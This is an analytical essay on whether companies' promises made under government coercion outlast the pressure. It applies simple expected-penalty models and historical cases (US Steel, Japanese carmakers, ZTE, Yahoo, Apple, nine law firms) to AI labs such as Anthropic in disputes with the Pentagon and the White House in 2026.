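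Companies that join late also tend to do less. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho found in 2010 that early members of a climate programme for American electricity companies had cut emissions more than late members. The early members had also faced more political pressure. The first signatories of the White House's 2023 AI commitments also outscored the later ones, though perhaps for other reasons.

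Researchers could argue about the 33/50 programme in such detail because a separate law required American factories to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they had joined. No comparable public record exists for most of what AI companies have promised, so a similar study of the September accord would have to rely largely on what the companies and their auditors choose to publish.

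## Predicting whether a promise will outlast the pressure

When a company gives in to a government threat, it promises to do what the government asked, and the government promises, often without writing it down, to stop pressuring it. Either side can break its promise while the other keeps its own. The company may quietly stop complying once officials have moved on, and officials who have won one concession may come back for another.

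### When a coerced promise is worth keeping

Take a company that complies only out of fear. It will keep its promise as long as the punishment it expects for breaking it is at least as large as the gain:

d × s × P ≥ G

Here d is the chance that someone detects the breach, s is the chance that the threat still stands by then, P is the penalty, and G is what the company gains by breaking its promise.

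Suppose that d is 0.5, s is 0.8 and P is 100. The expected penalty is 40, so a company that would gain 30 by breaking its promise keeps it. If the company comes to think it half as likely that anyone would still act on the threat, s falls to 0.4 and the expected penalty falls to 20. The company then breaks its promise, even though the penalty is the same size and nobody has withdrawn the threat.

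With these numbers, the promise fails once s drops below 0.6. If the threat has an 80 per cent chance of remaining in place each year, s is 0.8 after one year, 0.64 after two and about 0.51 after three. The promise would last two years and fail in the third. Real threats fade less smoothly, because a court order can remove one in a day and an appeal can bring it back.

The chance of detection, d, differs greatly between the two kinds of promise governments ask for. If a lab accepts an "all lawful uses" term and then blocks a lawful use, the military user sees the refusal. With d at 0.9, the expected penalty is still 36 when s has fallen to 0.4, and the lab keeps its promise. If a lab promises to test its models before release and outsiders would catch only one breach in five, the expected penalty is 20 even while the threat is certain, so the promise fails from the first day. The same threat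 can therefore stop a company from restoring a safeguard for years but never make it adopt one.

The condition doesn't cover companies that keep a promise because they gave their word or came to agree with it. It is most useful when a company has openly said it dislikes the promise.

### What holds a promise in place afterwards

A promise can survive the threat that produced it if breaking it has become expensive for other reasons. Let L be the loss that a company would suffer from anyone other than the officials who made the threat, such as customers or a court. The condition becomes:

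d × (s × P + L) ≥ G

When s has fallen to 0.4, an L of 20 is just enough for the promise to hold. If the threat has disappeared entirely, L has to be 60.

**Sunk costs** reduce what a company gains by breaking its promise. Suppose a testing programme costs 20 to set up and 10 a year to run. A company that breaks its promise before setting up the programme saves 30 in the first year. Once it has paid for the setup, it can save only 10. An expected penalty of 20 is then enough to keep the tests going, but would not have been enough to get them started. A pledge is therefore most fragile in its first months. Concessions can become fixed in the same way, since a lab that has retrained a model to stop refusing military requests must pay for more training to restore the refusals.

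A promise can also last because customers come to rely on it. American comic-book publishers adopted a strict code in 1954, after Senate hearings on whether comics caused juvenile crime. Congress never passed a law, and the senators soon lost interest, but the code lasted for decades because many distributors would not carry a comic without its seal. It weakened from the 1970s, as specialist shops began selling comics without the seal and gave publishers another way to reach readers. Marvel abandoned the code in 2001, and the last two large publishers followed in 2011. An AI company's promise of outside audits could last in the same way if banks and hospitals began to require an audit before buying.

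A promise can become more or less likely to last when rivals make it too. If every lab tests its models, testing puts none of them at a disadvantage, but a lab that stopped would gain a lead. Adoption by rivals helps most when it creates a standard that buyers expect, because a lab that drops out is then easy to spot. The effect is clearer for military terms. OpenAI, xAI and Google have all accepted some form of "all lawful uses", so even without a threat from officials, a lab that signed reluctantly would have little to gain by restoring its limits, because it would probably lose the work to one of them.

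Later legislation can hold companies to a promise after the original pressure fades. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised governments that they would publish frontier safety frameworks. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to do so, so those companies can no longer drop the practice when diplomatic pressure ends, though they can still weaken the commitments in their frameworks.

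### The government's promise to stop

A threat works only if its target believes that giving in will help. Thomas Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" implies "and if you stop I won't". He thought this implied promise was hard to make believable when the demand is for the other side to give ground. The person making the demand must also promise, in his words, that "I won't try again for the second mile".

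Political scientists say there is a commitment problem when a party cannot make a believable promise about its own future conduct. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) counted this among the main causes of war, alongside private information. No authority can enforce agreements between states, so each has to judge whether the other will still want to keep the deal later. The danger is greatest when the deal makes one side stronger. If a state gives up a mountain pass to avoid a war, it will find the next war harder to win, and its neighbour can't credibly promise not to take advantage.

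Some concessions weaken an AI lab's position in later negotiations. A lab that hands over a copy of its model, or turns away private customers to build for the Pentagon, has less to bargain with next time, whereas a lab that accepts a lower price is just as able to refuse the next demand. Deleting a usage restriction falls between these. The lab keeps its technology and its other business, but it can no longer say that its policy has always been the same for everyone.

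### Why weak targets resist strong states

In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, presents a dataset of 210 episodes in which one state explicitly told another to change the existing situation and threatened military force if it refused. Such threats are called compellent, in contrast to deterrent threats, which try to keep things as they are. Hegseth's ultimatum had the same form but did not threaten military force. It also set an explicit deadline, which compellent threats rarely do.

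States usually make these threats against much weaker opponents, yet the threats often fail. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, attributes this to the damage that giving in would do to the target's reputation. A state that gives in looks easy to coerce, so it expects to lose more than what it concedes. A challenger that understood this could persuade even a target worried about its reputation by asking for less or paying compensation. But Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate the damage and offer too little.

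He illustrates the argument with the Soviet Union's demands on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted islands and a strip of border land near Leningrad, and offered a larger area elsewhere in exchange. Finland refused, lost the war that followed, and had to give up more land than Stalin first asked for, but it stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had agreed to accept Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next summer. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have demanded more from Finland if it had agreed, but the Finns had good reason to suspect he would.

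In a 2016 study, Sechser found that targets were more likely to resist a challenger that was close to them, had a history of aggression against them, or could send its forces far from home. All three make future demands more likely. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro note in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that, as Sechser acknowledges, these data cannot show that targets resisted because they feared future demands. They add that some of these factors probably make a threat more believable, which should push a target to comply. If so, the fear of further demands must have outweighed that effect.

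Cebul and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of Americans. Participants read about an imaginary dispute in which China made a demand of the United States. The researchers varied how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. People were more willing to comply when they believed both China's threat and its promise to stop. Making China more powerful strengthened the threat but weakened the promise, while a record of restraint made the promise more believable. The participants were ordinary citizens responding to an invented crisis, with no company or career at stake, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

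Libya shows how a government can make such a promise believable and then lose that credibility. Before he gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not try to remove him. In 2011 the United States joined a military campaign against his government, and the next ruler who receives such an assurance will remember that.

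Companies differ in important ways from the states in Sechser's data, which include no threats against non-state targets and no purely economic threats. A company can also sue or move its business elsewhere, which a small country next to a large one cannot do. The data also exclude unspoken demands. Sechser thinks this is a minor problem because it is hard to hint at a specific action, but an agency that controls contracts and licences can probably hint effectively. Companies that comply with a hint never enter the public record, so a study of open threats would overstate how often companies resist.

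Sechser's work also casts some doubt on making an example of those who refuse. According to the University of Virginia, he found that carrying out threats seems to do little for a state's reputation and to have considerable drawbacks. The Pentagon's experience does not clearly support or contradict him. Google accepted "any lawful purpose" two months after Hegseth punished Anthropic, but it had dropped its own ban on weapons work a year earlier and might have signed anyway.

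### The price of repeated demands

The fear of a second demand can be added to the calculation for a one-off bargain, in which a lab compared the cost of conceding, K, with the expected harm from refusing. Suppose that each concession brings another demand of the same size with probability r. Suppose also that the lab gives a cost in the next round only δ times the weight of the same cost today, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If the lab gives in every time, its expected total cost is:

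K + δrK + (δr)²K + … = K/(1 − δr)

With r at 0.6 and δ at 0.9, the total is K/0.46, or about 2.2K. In the earlier example, a lab that faced an even chance of losing 600 would concede if its restriction was worth less than 300 to it. Once it allows for repeated demands, it should concede only if the restriction is worth less than 138. The total rises steeply with r, from about 1.4K at 0.3 to more than 5K at 0.9.

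However, refusing may not end the matter either. Let u be the chance that a refusal leads to a fresh threat. The lab should then concede only if

K/(1 − δr) < (p × H)/(1 − δu),

where p × H is the expected harm from refusing once. If r and u are equal, the two denominators cancel and the simple rule was right all along. Repeated demands are a reason to refuse only if conceding makes the next demand more likely than refusing would. With u at 0.2, the lab in the example should concede if its restriction is worth less than about 168.

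Sechser's theory implies that u is smaller than r, because a target that refuses earns a reputation for toughness. Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that a target refuses when it expects the challenger to pursue intolerable demands even if the target concedes, so conceding would gain it nothing. On Sechser's account, a lab that deals with many agencies and foreign governments should worry about who is watching, whereas on Cebul and colleagues' account it should ask only whether these officials have stopped in the past when they got what they wanted.

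The Anthropic dispute helps little in estimating r. Officials had asked for all lawful uses from the start, so when the Pentagon kept pressing the company to drop its last two restrictions after it had dropped the others, it was still making the same demand. The White House accord is a clearer case, since the companies that signed it in September had to agree to deadlines in December. That second demand was probably good for the public. A high r is bad for the company, but its effect on everyone else may be different.

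### When the government pays for breaking its word

An American company can go to a court that can order the stronger side to pay, which Finland could not do. But the law lets the government break many of its promises, sometimes cheaply.

When the government ends a contract under the usual clause that lets it do so for its own convenience, it pays the reasonable costs of stopping, but the contractor loses the profit it expected on the remaining work. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Court of Claims refused to let the Navy rely on such a clause after the Navy gave a contractor's work to a cheaper supplier it had known about when it signed the contract. The Federal Circuit narrowed that protection in 1996, and contractors challenging a termination now generally have to prove bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion. A lab could therefore give up its restrictions to save a two-year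 contract and lose it anyway a few months later.

The sovereign acts doctrine gives the government a second way to avoid liability under a contract. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a dealer bought silk from an army department, but another part of the government stopped freight shipments of silk, and the price fell before his silk arrived. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine, holding that the government, as a party to a contract, is not liable when its "public and general" acts interfere with performance. Without some rule of this kind, contractors could bring claims over any new law that inconvenienced them.

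*United States v. Winstar* (1996) set an important limit. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. The failing banks owed more than they owned, and regulators agreed to let the buyers count the gap as an asset, called goodwill, toward their required capital. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted this practice, which left several buyers below the legal minimum. Regulators seized two of the three whose cases reached the Supreme Court.

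The Court ruled for the banks by seven votes to two, though the majority did not agree on all the reasons. Justice David Souter's opinion held that the regulators had promised to bear the loss if the rules changed. They had not promised that Congress would leave the rules alone, a promise they had no power to make. Congress remained free to pass its law, but the government had to pay for the law's effect on the contracts. Souter also rejected the sovereign acts defence, because a large part of the law's effect was to release the government from its own bargains.

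Under *Winstar*, a lab might recover money if the Pentagon had agreed in a contract to bear the cost of a later designation. A law that regulated every military AI supplier would look public and general, like the freight embargo in *Horowitz*, but an order against one named company, like the one Trump issued in February, is much harder to describe that way. The contract would have to state the promise clearly, however, and officials rarely put a promise to stop threatening someone into a contract. Compensation is also too slow for a lab that needs its customers back within a month. Glendale Federal, the bank that survived, received a final judgment of about $381 million in 2004, 15 years after Congress changed the rules.

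### One government with several voices

A government's promise to stop pressing a company also depends on which official makes it. In early September 2026, two senior officials publicly disagreed about whether the government's quarrel with Anthropic was over. On 1 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and that the company had "done what we asked", as reported by Curi (2026) in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. The next day he told Bloomberg TV that the company's differences with the government were resolved. On 3 September, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk at the Pentagon "and for the Defense Industrial Base", the companies that supply the military, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite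 court ruling*.

The two men were mostly talking about different disputes. 杨 reports in *美商务部长称Anthropic已化解与政府分歧*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the Commerce Department had restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because officials feared attackers would get around the models' safeguards and use them for hacking. Lutnick worked with Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, to settle the problem, and the department lifted the controls in late June. The Pentagon's complaint was about usage restrictions, and nothing Anthropic did for Lutnick had changed those. Michael was also right that one designation still stood, but he did not mention that Judge Lin had struck down the other a week earlier.

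Lutnick's department made a demand, got what it wanted and removed the restrictions, as a government must if its promises are to be believed. That record should reassure a company the next time Commerce asks for something, but it is little guide to how the Pentagon would act. Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*, also credits much of the reconciliation to Brown's personal dealings with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Any understanding between them may not last after they leave.

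Dealing with several offices raises the chance of another demand, even if each office is fairly restrained. Suppose three offices each have a 20 per cent chance of making a new demand in a given year, and decide independently. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. If one office makes a completely reliable promise to stop, the chance falls only to 36 per cent.

A company that relies on an official who lacks authority usually has no legal remedy. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a government agent told Idaho farmers that their reseeded wheat was insured, although the regulations excluded it. A drought destroyed most of the crop, and the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing, because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official lacks the authority he appears to have. Lutnick had no authority to cancel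 a Pentagon designation, and he did not claim to.

The following weeks confirmed that each official could speak only for his own part of the government. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation, a ruling that Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Four days later Amodei signed the White House accord beside the president, and in October the GSA expanded its own agreement with Anthropic.

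Trump could have settled the disagreement, since the Pentagon answers to him. He had said in June that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*). The designation stayed in force, and three months later his administration's lawyers won the case defending it.

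## Comparing what happened to other firms pressed by states

No AI company has been under a coerced promise long enough to show how such promises hold up over time, but companies in other industries have. US Steel, Japan's carmakers, the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and nine large American law firms all gave the US government much of what it demanded. Yahoo and Apple resisted, as did four law firms that faced the same threat as the nine.

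| Case | Demand | Threat | Alternatives | Response and form of promise | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel, 1962 | Withdraw a price rise | Lost defence orders and a criminal antitrust inquiry | Keep the higher price and risk losing customers to rivals | Withdrew it within three days, with no promise about future prices | Raised some prices a year later |
| Japanese carmakers, 1981 | Send fewer cars to America | An import quota set by Congress | Wait to see if the law passed | Japan's trade ministry announced a yearly limit | The limit lasted until 1994 |
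| ZTE, 2018 | Pay for breaking export law and accept outside supervision | A seven-year ban on buying US parts | Almost none | Signed a settlement with $1 billion in fines and $400 million in escrow | A suspended ban set to run until 2028 |
| Nine law firms, 2025 | Free legal work for causes the president supports | Executive orders against the firms | Sue, as four others did | Promised about $940 million of work on mostly secret terms | Some free work for the government, and a dispute over what the firms owe |
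| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Hand over users' messages without individual warrants | Fines of $250,000 a day, doubling weekly | Fight in a secret court | Fought, lost and obeyed | A later law kept the surveillance power |
| Apple, 2016 | Write software to help unlock a phone | Punishment for contempt of court | Fight in open court | Refused and promised nothing | No court ever decided the question |

### A price rise that lasted three days

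On 10 April 1962 Roger Blough, the chairman of US Steel, handed President Kennedy a press release announcing that the company would raise its prices by $6 a ton, or about 3.5 per cent, from midnight. Kennedy felt cheated. His officials had just helped persuade the steelworkers' union to accept a contract with no general wage increase, and he had expected prices to hold in return, though Blough had never promised this. Most of the other big producers announced the same increase over the next day or so.

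No statute let the president set steel prices, so his officials used other powers. The Justice Department began a grand jury inquiry into price-fixing, and FBI agents woke reporters before dawn to ask about remarks by the president of Bethlehem Steel. The Pentagon steered its purchases toward companies that had not raised prices. It gave Lukens Steel an order for submarine plate worth about $5 million. Lukens had lost the 1940 Supreme Court case about the government's freedom to choose its suppliers.

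Officials also telephoned Inland Steel, one of the few large producers that had not yet raised its price. On 13 April Inland announced that it would keep its old price. Bethlehem cancelled its increase that afternoon, and US Steel followed within hours. Inland's decision probably mattered more than the defence orders, since any customer could now try to buy the same steel for $6 a ton less. Demand was also weak that spring, so the increase might have failed even without Kennedy's intervention.

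US Steel had promised nothing about the future. In April 1963 a smaller producer, Wheeling Steel, raised the price of some products, and US Steel and others did the same. Kennedy said he could accept selective changes. He had stopped a general increase and won about a year of restraint. US Steel had lost little by retreating because it could raise its prices again when the market allowed.

### Export limits that outlived the demand for them

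American drivers turned to small cars after the oil shock of 1979, and by 1980 Japanese companies had more than a fifth of the US market. Ford and the car workers' union asked a federal trade commission for protection, but it refused. Senators John Danforth and Lloyd Bentsen then proposed a quota of 1.6 million Japanese cars a year. The Reagan administration disliked quotas and let Japan know that a voluntary limit would make the law unnecessary.

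On 1 May 1981 Japan's trade ministry announced an export limit of 1.68 million cars for the year that had begun in April. Japan had exported about 1.82 million in 1980, so the cut was about 140,000, compared with 220,000 under the senators' bill. This fits the economists' prediction that an industry will offer less than a law would require if the law might not pass.

A private pact among the carmakers to restrict exports might have broken American antitrust law, so the ministry set each company's share instead. This made the limit, which Japan had accepted voluntarily, compulsory for companies such as Toyota and Honda. The US attorney general, William French Smith, wrote that companies obeying such an order from their own government would probably be safe from antitrust liability.

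In March 1985 President Reagan said he would not ask Japan to renew the limit. Japan kept it anyway but raised it to 2.3 million cars. The ministry lowered it to 1.65 million in 1992, during an American recession, and ended it in 1994.

Fear of Congress explains part of this. The House of Representatives voted in 1982 and again in 1983 to require American parts and labour in cars sold in the United States, though the Senate never agreed. But the limit had also come to benefit Japanese carmakers. It made their cars scarce, so they could charge more for each one, and they used their quotas for larger and more expensive models. They also built factories in Ohio, Tennessee and Kentucky, whose output did not count toward the limit. By the late 1980s exports had fallen below the ceiling, so the promise barely restricted them.

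American car buyers paid for much of that comfort. A safety standard that large AI companies can easily meet but newcomers cannot might last for a similar reason, so the fact that it lasted would be poor evidence that it made anyone safer.

### A settlement with money in escrow

ZTE had admitted breaking the law before the government threatened its survival. In March 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to illegally sending American technology to Iran and accepted $1.19 billion in penalties, $300 million of it suspended. It also told the Commerce Department that it was disciplining the employees responsible. It had dismissed four senior ones but paid full bonuses to almost all of the other 35. In April 2018 the department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years.

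ZTE could not make most of its phones and network equipment without American chips and software. On 9 May it announced that its main operations had stopped. A court challenge had little chance, because export-control decisions are largely exempt from ordinary judicial review and ZTE had misled the department. President Trump, who was negotiating with China over trade, then said he wanted to get the company back into business.

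In June ZTE signed a new settlement. It paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted a team of outside compliance officers, chosen by the department, for ten years. The department lifted the ban in July but kept the power to impose a new ten-year ban if ZTE broke the terms. In effect, the settlement raised both the chance of detecting a breach and the penalty for it, which the 2017 agreement had not done for ZTE's promise about bonuses.

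Much of this was still in place years later. A Texas judge extended the term of a separate court-appointed monitor to 2022. He then found that ZTE had violated its probation in connection with an alleged visa fraud, but imposed no further punishment and let the probation end. The suspended ban was set to run until 2028.

Other parts of the government continued to act against ZTE after the settlement. In June 2018 the Senate voted to restore the ban, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the provision. In August, a month after ZTE regained access to its suppliers, Trump signed a defence law that barred federal agencies from buying its equipment. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new ZTE equipment for sale in the United States. The Commerce Department had kept its side of the settlement, but it could not make promises for Congress or the commission.

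### Yahoo's secret case and Apple's public one

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the government collect, without individual warrants, the messages of people it reasonably believed were abroad. That November officials ordered Yahoo to hand over such messages. Yahoo refused and argued that the orders violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The case went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, and Yahoo could not tell its users or shareholders that it was fighting the orders.

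Yahoo lost in April 2008 and appealed. Government lawyers then asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 for each day it refused to comply, and to double the daily fine every week. At that rate, four weeks of defiance would have cost about $26 million and eight weeks about $446 million. Yahoo began handing over the messages in May, before the appeal judges had heard its arguments. They ruled against it in August.

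Yahoo's duty came from a law, so it did not depend on a promise or on any official's continued interest. The temporary act had already expired, but Congress replaced it in July 2008 with a broader power, section 702, and renewed that power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Most people learned of Yahoo's resistance years later, and the government released the main documents only in September 2014.

The defeat may also have made Yahoo less willing to fight again. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming emails for US intelligence agencies. People Reuters interviewed said executives did not challenge the order to do this partly because they expected to lose. Yahoo called the report misleading.

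Apple's dispute with the FBI began after two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had a locked iPhone that one of them had used, and feared it would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work.

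The government had a sympathetic case. The attacker's public employer owned the phone and had agreed to the search, and officials said they wanted help with only one device. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, answered in a public letter that the software, once created, would put other iPhones at risk. Apple's lawyers argued that no law authorised the order and that forcing engineers to write code would violate the First Amendment. Unlike Yahoo, Apple could seek allies, and other technology companies filed briefs supporting it.

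The day before the hearing in March, the FBI said an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. The FBI got in without Apple and dropped the case a week later. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that the bureau had not explored all its options before telling the court that it needed Apple's help. The head of one FBI technical unit knew of a contractor that was about 90 per cent of the way to a solution. The government therefore needed Apple less than its lawyers realised, and less than they told the judge.

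Because the government withdrew, Apple won no precedent to protect itself or others. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had ruled for Apple in a similar case that February, but that ruling does not bind other judges. Apple also seems to have been more flexible outside court. Reuters reported in 2020 that Apple had dropped a plan to let customers fully encrypt their online backups after the FBI objected, though Reuters could not establish exactly why. Apple introduced such an option in 2022, but withdrew it from British customers in February 2025 after the UK government secretly ordered the company to provide access.

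### Nine law firms that signed and four that sued

The law firms allow a closer comparison because officials made similar threats to firms that then chose differently. On 6 March 2025 Trump signed an executive order against Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. In the order he accused the firm of dishonest conduct and of discriminating through its diversity programmes, and sought to suspend its security clearances and federal contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The orders against Perkins Coie and other firms also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. This requirement could easily lead a contractor to switch to another law firm. A year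 later, Hegseth's announcement about military contractors put Anthropic's customers in much the same position.

Perkins Coie sued on 11 March. The next day Judge Beryl Howell temporarily blocked the parts of the order about contracts, hiring and access to government buildings. She struck down the whole order on 2 May. Her opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) called it "an unprecedented attack" on the independence of lawyers. WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey also sued over orders against them, and all won. The judge in Susman Godfrey's case found the order "unconstitutional from beginning to end", according to Michigan Public's *A fourth judge has blocked a Trump executive order* (2025).

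Paul Weiss settled instead. Trump signed an order against the firm on 14 March, and on 20 March, eight days after Howell's first ruling, it promised $40 million of free legal work. Eight more firms had made deals by 11 April, though Trump had issued no orders against them. By then three firms had won temporary court orders, so the later signers would find it hard to claim duress, since they could plainly have sued.

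The signers still had a reasonable argument, because a court that blocks an executive order can't stop worried clients from leaving. Brad Karp, then the chairman of Paul Weiss, told colleagues that the order "could easily have destroyed our firm" because it threatened clients' government contracts. Several of the signers earn most of their money from mergers and other deals, and their clients often need government approval. Firms that mainly litigate may even attract clients by fighting the government, so the firms that signed and those that fought did not face quite the same losses.

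### What the signers promised and delivered

The pledges grew as more firms signed. The three firms after Paul Weiss pledged $100 million each, and then four of the richest pledged $125 million each, ABA Journal reported. With another $100 million from Cadwalader, the total came to $940 million. But Kirkland & Ellis's pledge was only roughly 1.4 per cent of its 2024 revenue of about $8.8 billion, and the firm could spread the work over several years.

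The firms' obligations are much less clear. Best Law Firms' *Trump’s Campaign Against Big Law Isn’t Over* describes the deals as unwritten. But one signer referred in a letter to "the Agreement", and said it covered helping veterans and other public servants, fairness in the justice system, and fighting antisemitism. According to AlterNet's *Complete independence*, the signer also denied in the letter that the administration could choose the firm's clients or cases. Trump had a broader idea of the deals. At a cabinet meeting on 10 April 2025, he suggested using the firms in tariff negotiations, as lawmakers noted in letters published by the Office of Rep. Min, a Democratic congressman.

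Kirkland and Paul Weiss represented the Commerce Department on trade matters without charge, Above the Law reported, citing the New York Times. It is hard to see how that work helps veterans or fights antisemitism, so either the firms volunteered for extra work or the deals expanded after signing. Other firms behaved as if little had changed. Milbank's partners joined a lawsuit against Trump's tariffs and defended two New Jersey cities against the administration, according to the ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals*.

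The most valuable concession may be an unwritten one, to avoid politically sensitive cases. Masnick (2026), in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, found it unclear how much of the promised free work firms had done, but cited reporting by the legal journalist David Lat that large firms were mostly missing from court challenges to Trump's policies. Best Law Firms likewise says that people in politically sensitive cases, such as immigration, have struggled to find free lawyers. The orders may have had this effect even at firms that never made a deal, and firms need not explain why they decline a case.

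Nobody has a clear right to enforce the law firms' promises. Veteran lawyers doubt that the deals are legally valid, according to WBHM's *Trump's deals with law firms*, so the deals depend mainly on each firm's fear of a new order. A firm may also be able to escape its deal by merging. Cadwalader has joined Hogan Lovells, which had made no deal, and Hogan Lovells says that Cadwalader's promises do not apply to the combined firm, Masnick reports.

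### Clients, staff and further demands

Some clients punished the signers. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that at least 11 large companies were moving work away from firms that had settled, or giving more to firms that had resisted. Four prominent partners left Paul Weiss that May to start their own firm, though they did not publicly blame the deal. Above the Law (2025), a legal news site that fiercely opposed the deals, reported that law students had pledged not to work for the signers. In *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later*, Strom (2026) concluded that the agreement had weakened the firm's reputation. Still, a firm can lose some admired lawyers and several clients and remain extremely profitable, and Lat judged in the summer of 2026 that the signers had not fared badly. Masnick acknowledged Lat's view but argued the opposite.

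The next demand on law firms arose from a lawsuit. The American Bar Association sued the administration in June 2025 over what it called a policy of intimidating law firms, and a federal judge let the case proceed on 31 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA’s Trump ‘Law Firm Intimidation’ Suit Gets Greenlight* (2026). The association asked for the files of Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals. The Justice Department tried to block the request. In early July it demanded similar records from 14 law firms and summoned their leaders to testify, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DOJ Subpoenas 14 Law Firms Over Trump Executive Orders and Deals*. The department said it only wanted the association to get the information from its own members rather than from a presidential adviser.

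All nine signers received subpoenas, as did the four firms that had sued and Covington & Burling, which Trump had targeted with a memorandum. Signing therefore did not protect the nine from this demand, and it left them in a more awkward position than the firms that had sued. Some signers feared that opposing a subpoena would bring the executive order they had signed deals to avoid, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Trump Administration Subpoenas Law Firms, Escalating Pressure Campaign*. The four firms that sued already had court rulings against such orders.

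Refusing did not end the pressure either. Susman Godfrey represents the American Bar Association in its lawsuit, and on 17 July the Justice Department asked the judge to remove the firm from the case, according to Common Dreams' *Capitulation to Trump Is a Losing Strategy, Again*. The department renewed that request in August, according to Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case*.

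The government has kept one part of its implied promise. Law & Crime reported that government lawyers told the court Trump had issued no new orders against law firms since the association sued. But this was true of firms that had never made a deal as well as the nine that had, so it is difficult to say what the nine were still getting from their deals.

### The law firms' appeals

The four victories are not yet final. On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop its appeals, which would have left all four rulings in place. It reversed that decision within a day and gave no reason. The D.C. Circuit let the department continue its appeals and heard the cases on 14 May.

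Government lawyers argued that judges may not second-guess the president's decisions on security clearances or stop him from ordering investigations into racial discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. Their clearance argument is the strongest, because courts have long been reluctant to review such decisions, but it does much less to justify pressuring a firm's clients. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* reported that the department seemed to make little progress at the hearing. Observers expected a ruling within weeks, but the firms were still waiting for one in late July.

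If the government won, the firms that signed would look more prudent, because they would have avoided orders that were at least partly lawful. The firms that sued would still have had more than a year of protection while their clients decided whether to stay.

### Which concessions lasted

The severity of the threat does not explain how long a concession survived. ZTE faced closure and the carmakers faced only a bill in Congress, yet the carmakers kept their limit for 13 years. The limit lasted because it became profitable for them and a ministry allocated the quotas. ZTE's settlement brought it no such profit, but the government held its money and had people inside the company. US Steel's promise was not profitable and nobody supervised it, and the company raised prices at the next good opportunity. The law firms' deals most resemble US Steel's retreat in this respect, because the president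 can punish a firm but has no agreed way to measure whether it has done enough.

Being able to go to court allowed firms to resist but did not make them likely to. The four law firms that sued had protection within days of filing, and Apple could keep selling phones while it waited for a hearing. ZTE had no comparable legal option, and no court could have made customers buy US Steel's more expensive product. The nine law firms that settled were among the best-informed litigants in the country, but they had to guess how their clients would react, and a favourable ruling could not control that reaction.

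ZTE and the law firms found that giving in to one office seldom satisfied the others. Firms that resisted also faced new demands. Susman Godfrey had to defend its place in the bar association's case, and in 2020 the attorney general publicly pressed Apple over another attacker's phones. These cases don't clearly show that conceding brought more new demands than refusing.

### How far the comparison reaches

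These cases became known because somebody sued or the president announced a victory. The comparison therefore omits companies that gave in privately and officials who backed down before anyone noticed. Yahoo's case was itself unknown to the public for its first several years. The reports about Yahoo's email searches and Apple's backup plan suggest that even companies famous for resisting may give in when few people are watching.

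The nine law firms' decisions influenced one another, so they should not count as nine separate pieces of evidence. Each later firm knew what the earlier signers had conceded, and each new deal made refusal look more isolating for the next firm. The same is true of the AI companies negotiating with the Pentagon, since OpenAI and Google knew what Anthropic had refused and what had happened to it.

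A large AI lab is harder to replace than a steel mill or a law firm, so it has more bargaining power than most of these companies had. But the effects of its concessions can be harder to undo. A steelmaker could quickly restore its price, and a law firm could finish its free work and return to normal. If a lab removes a restriction on surveillance and later restores it, the people the government watched in the meantime do not get their privacy back.

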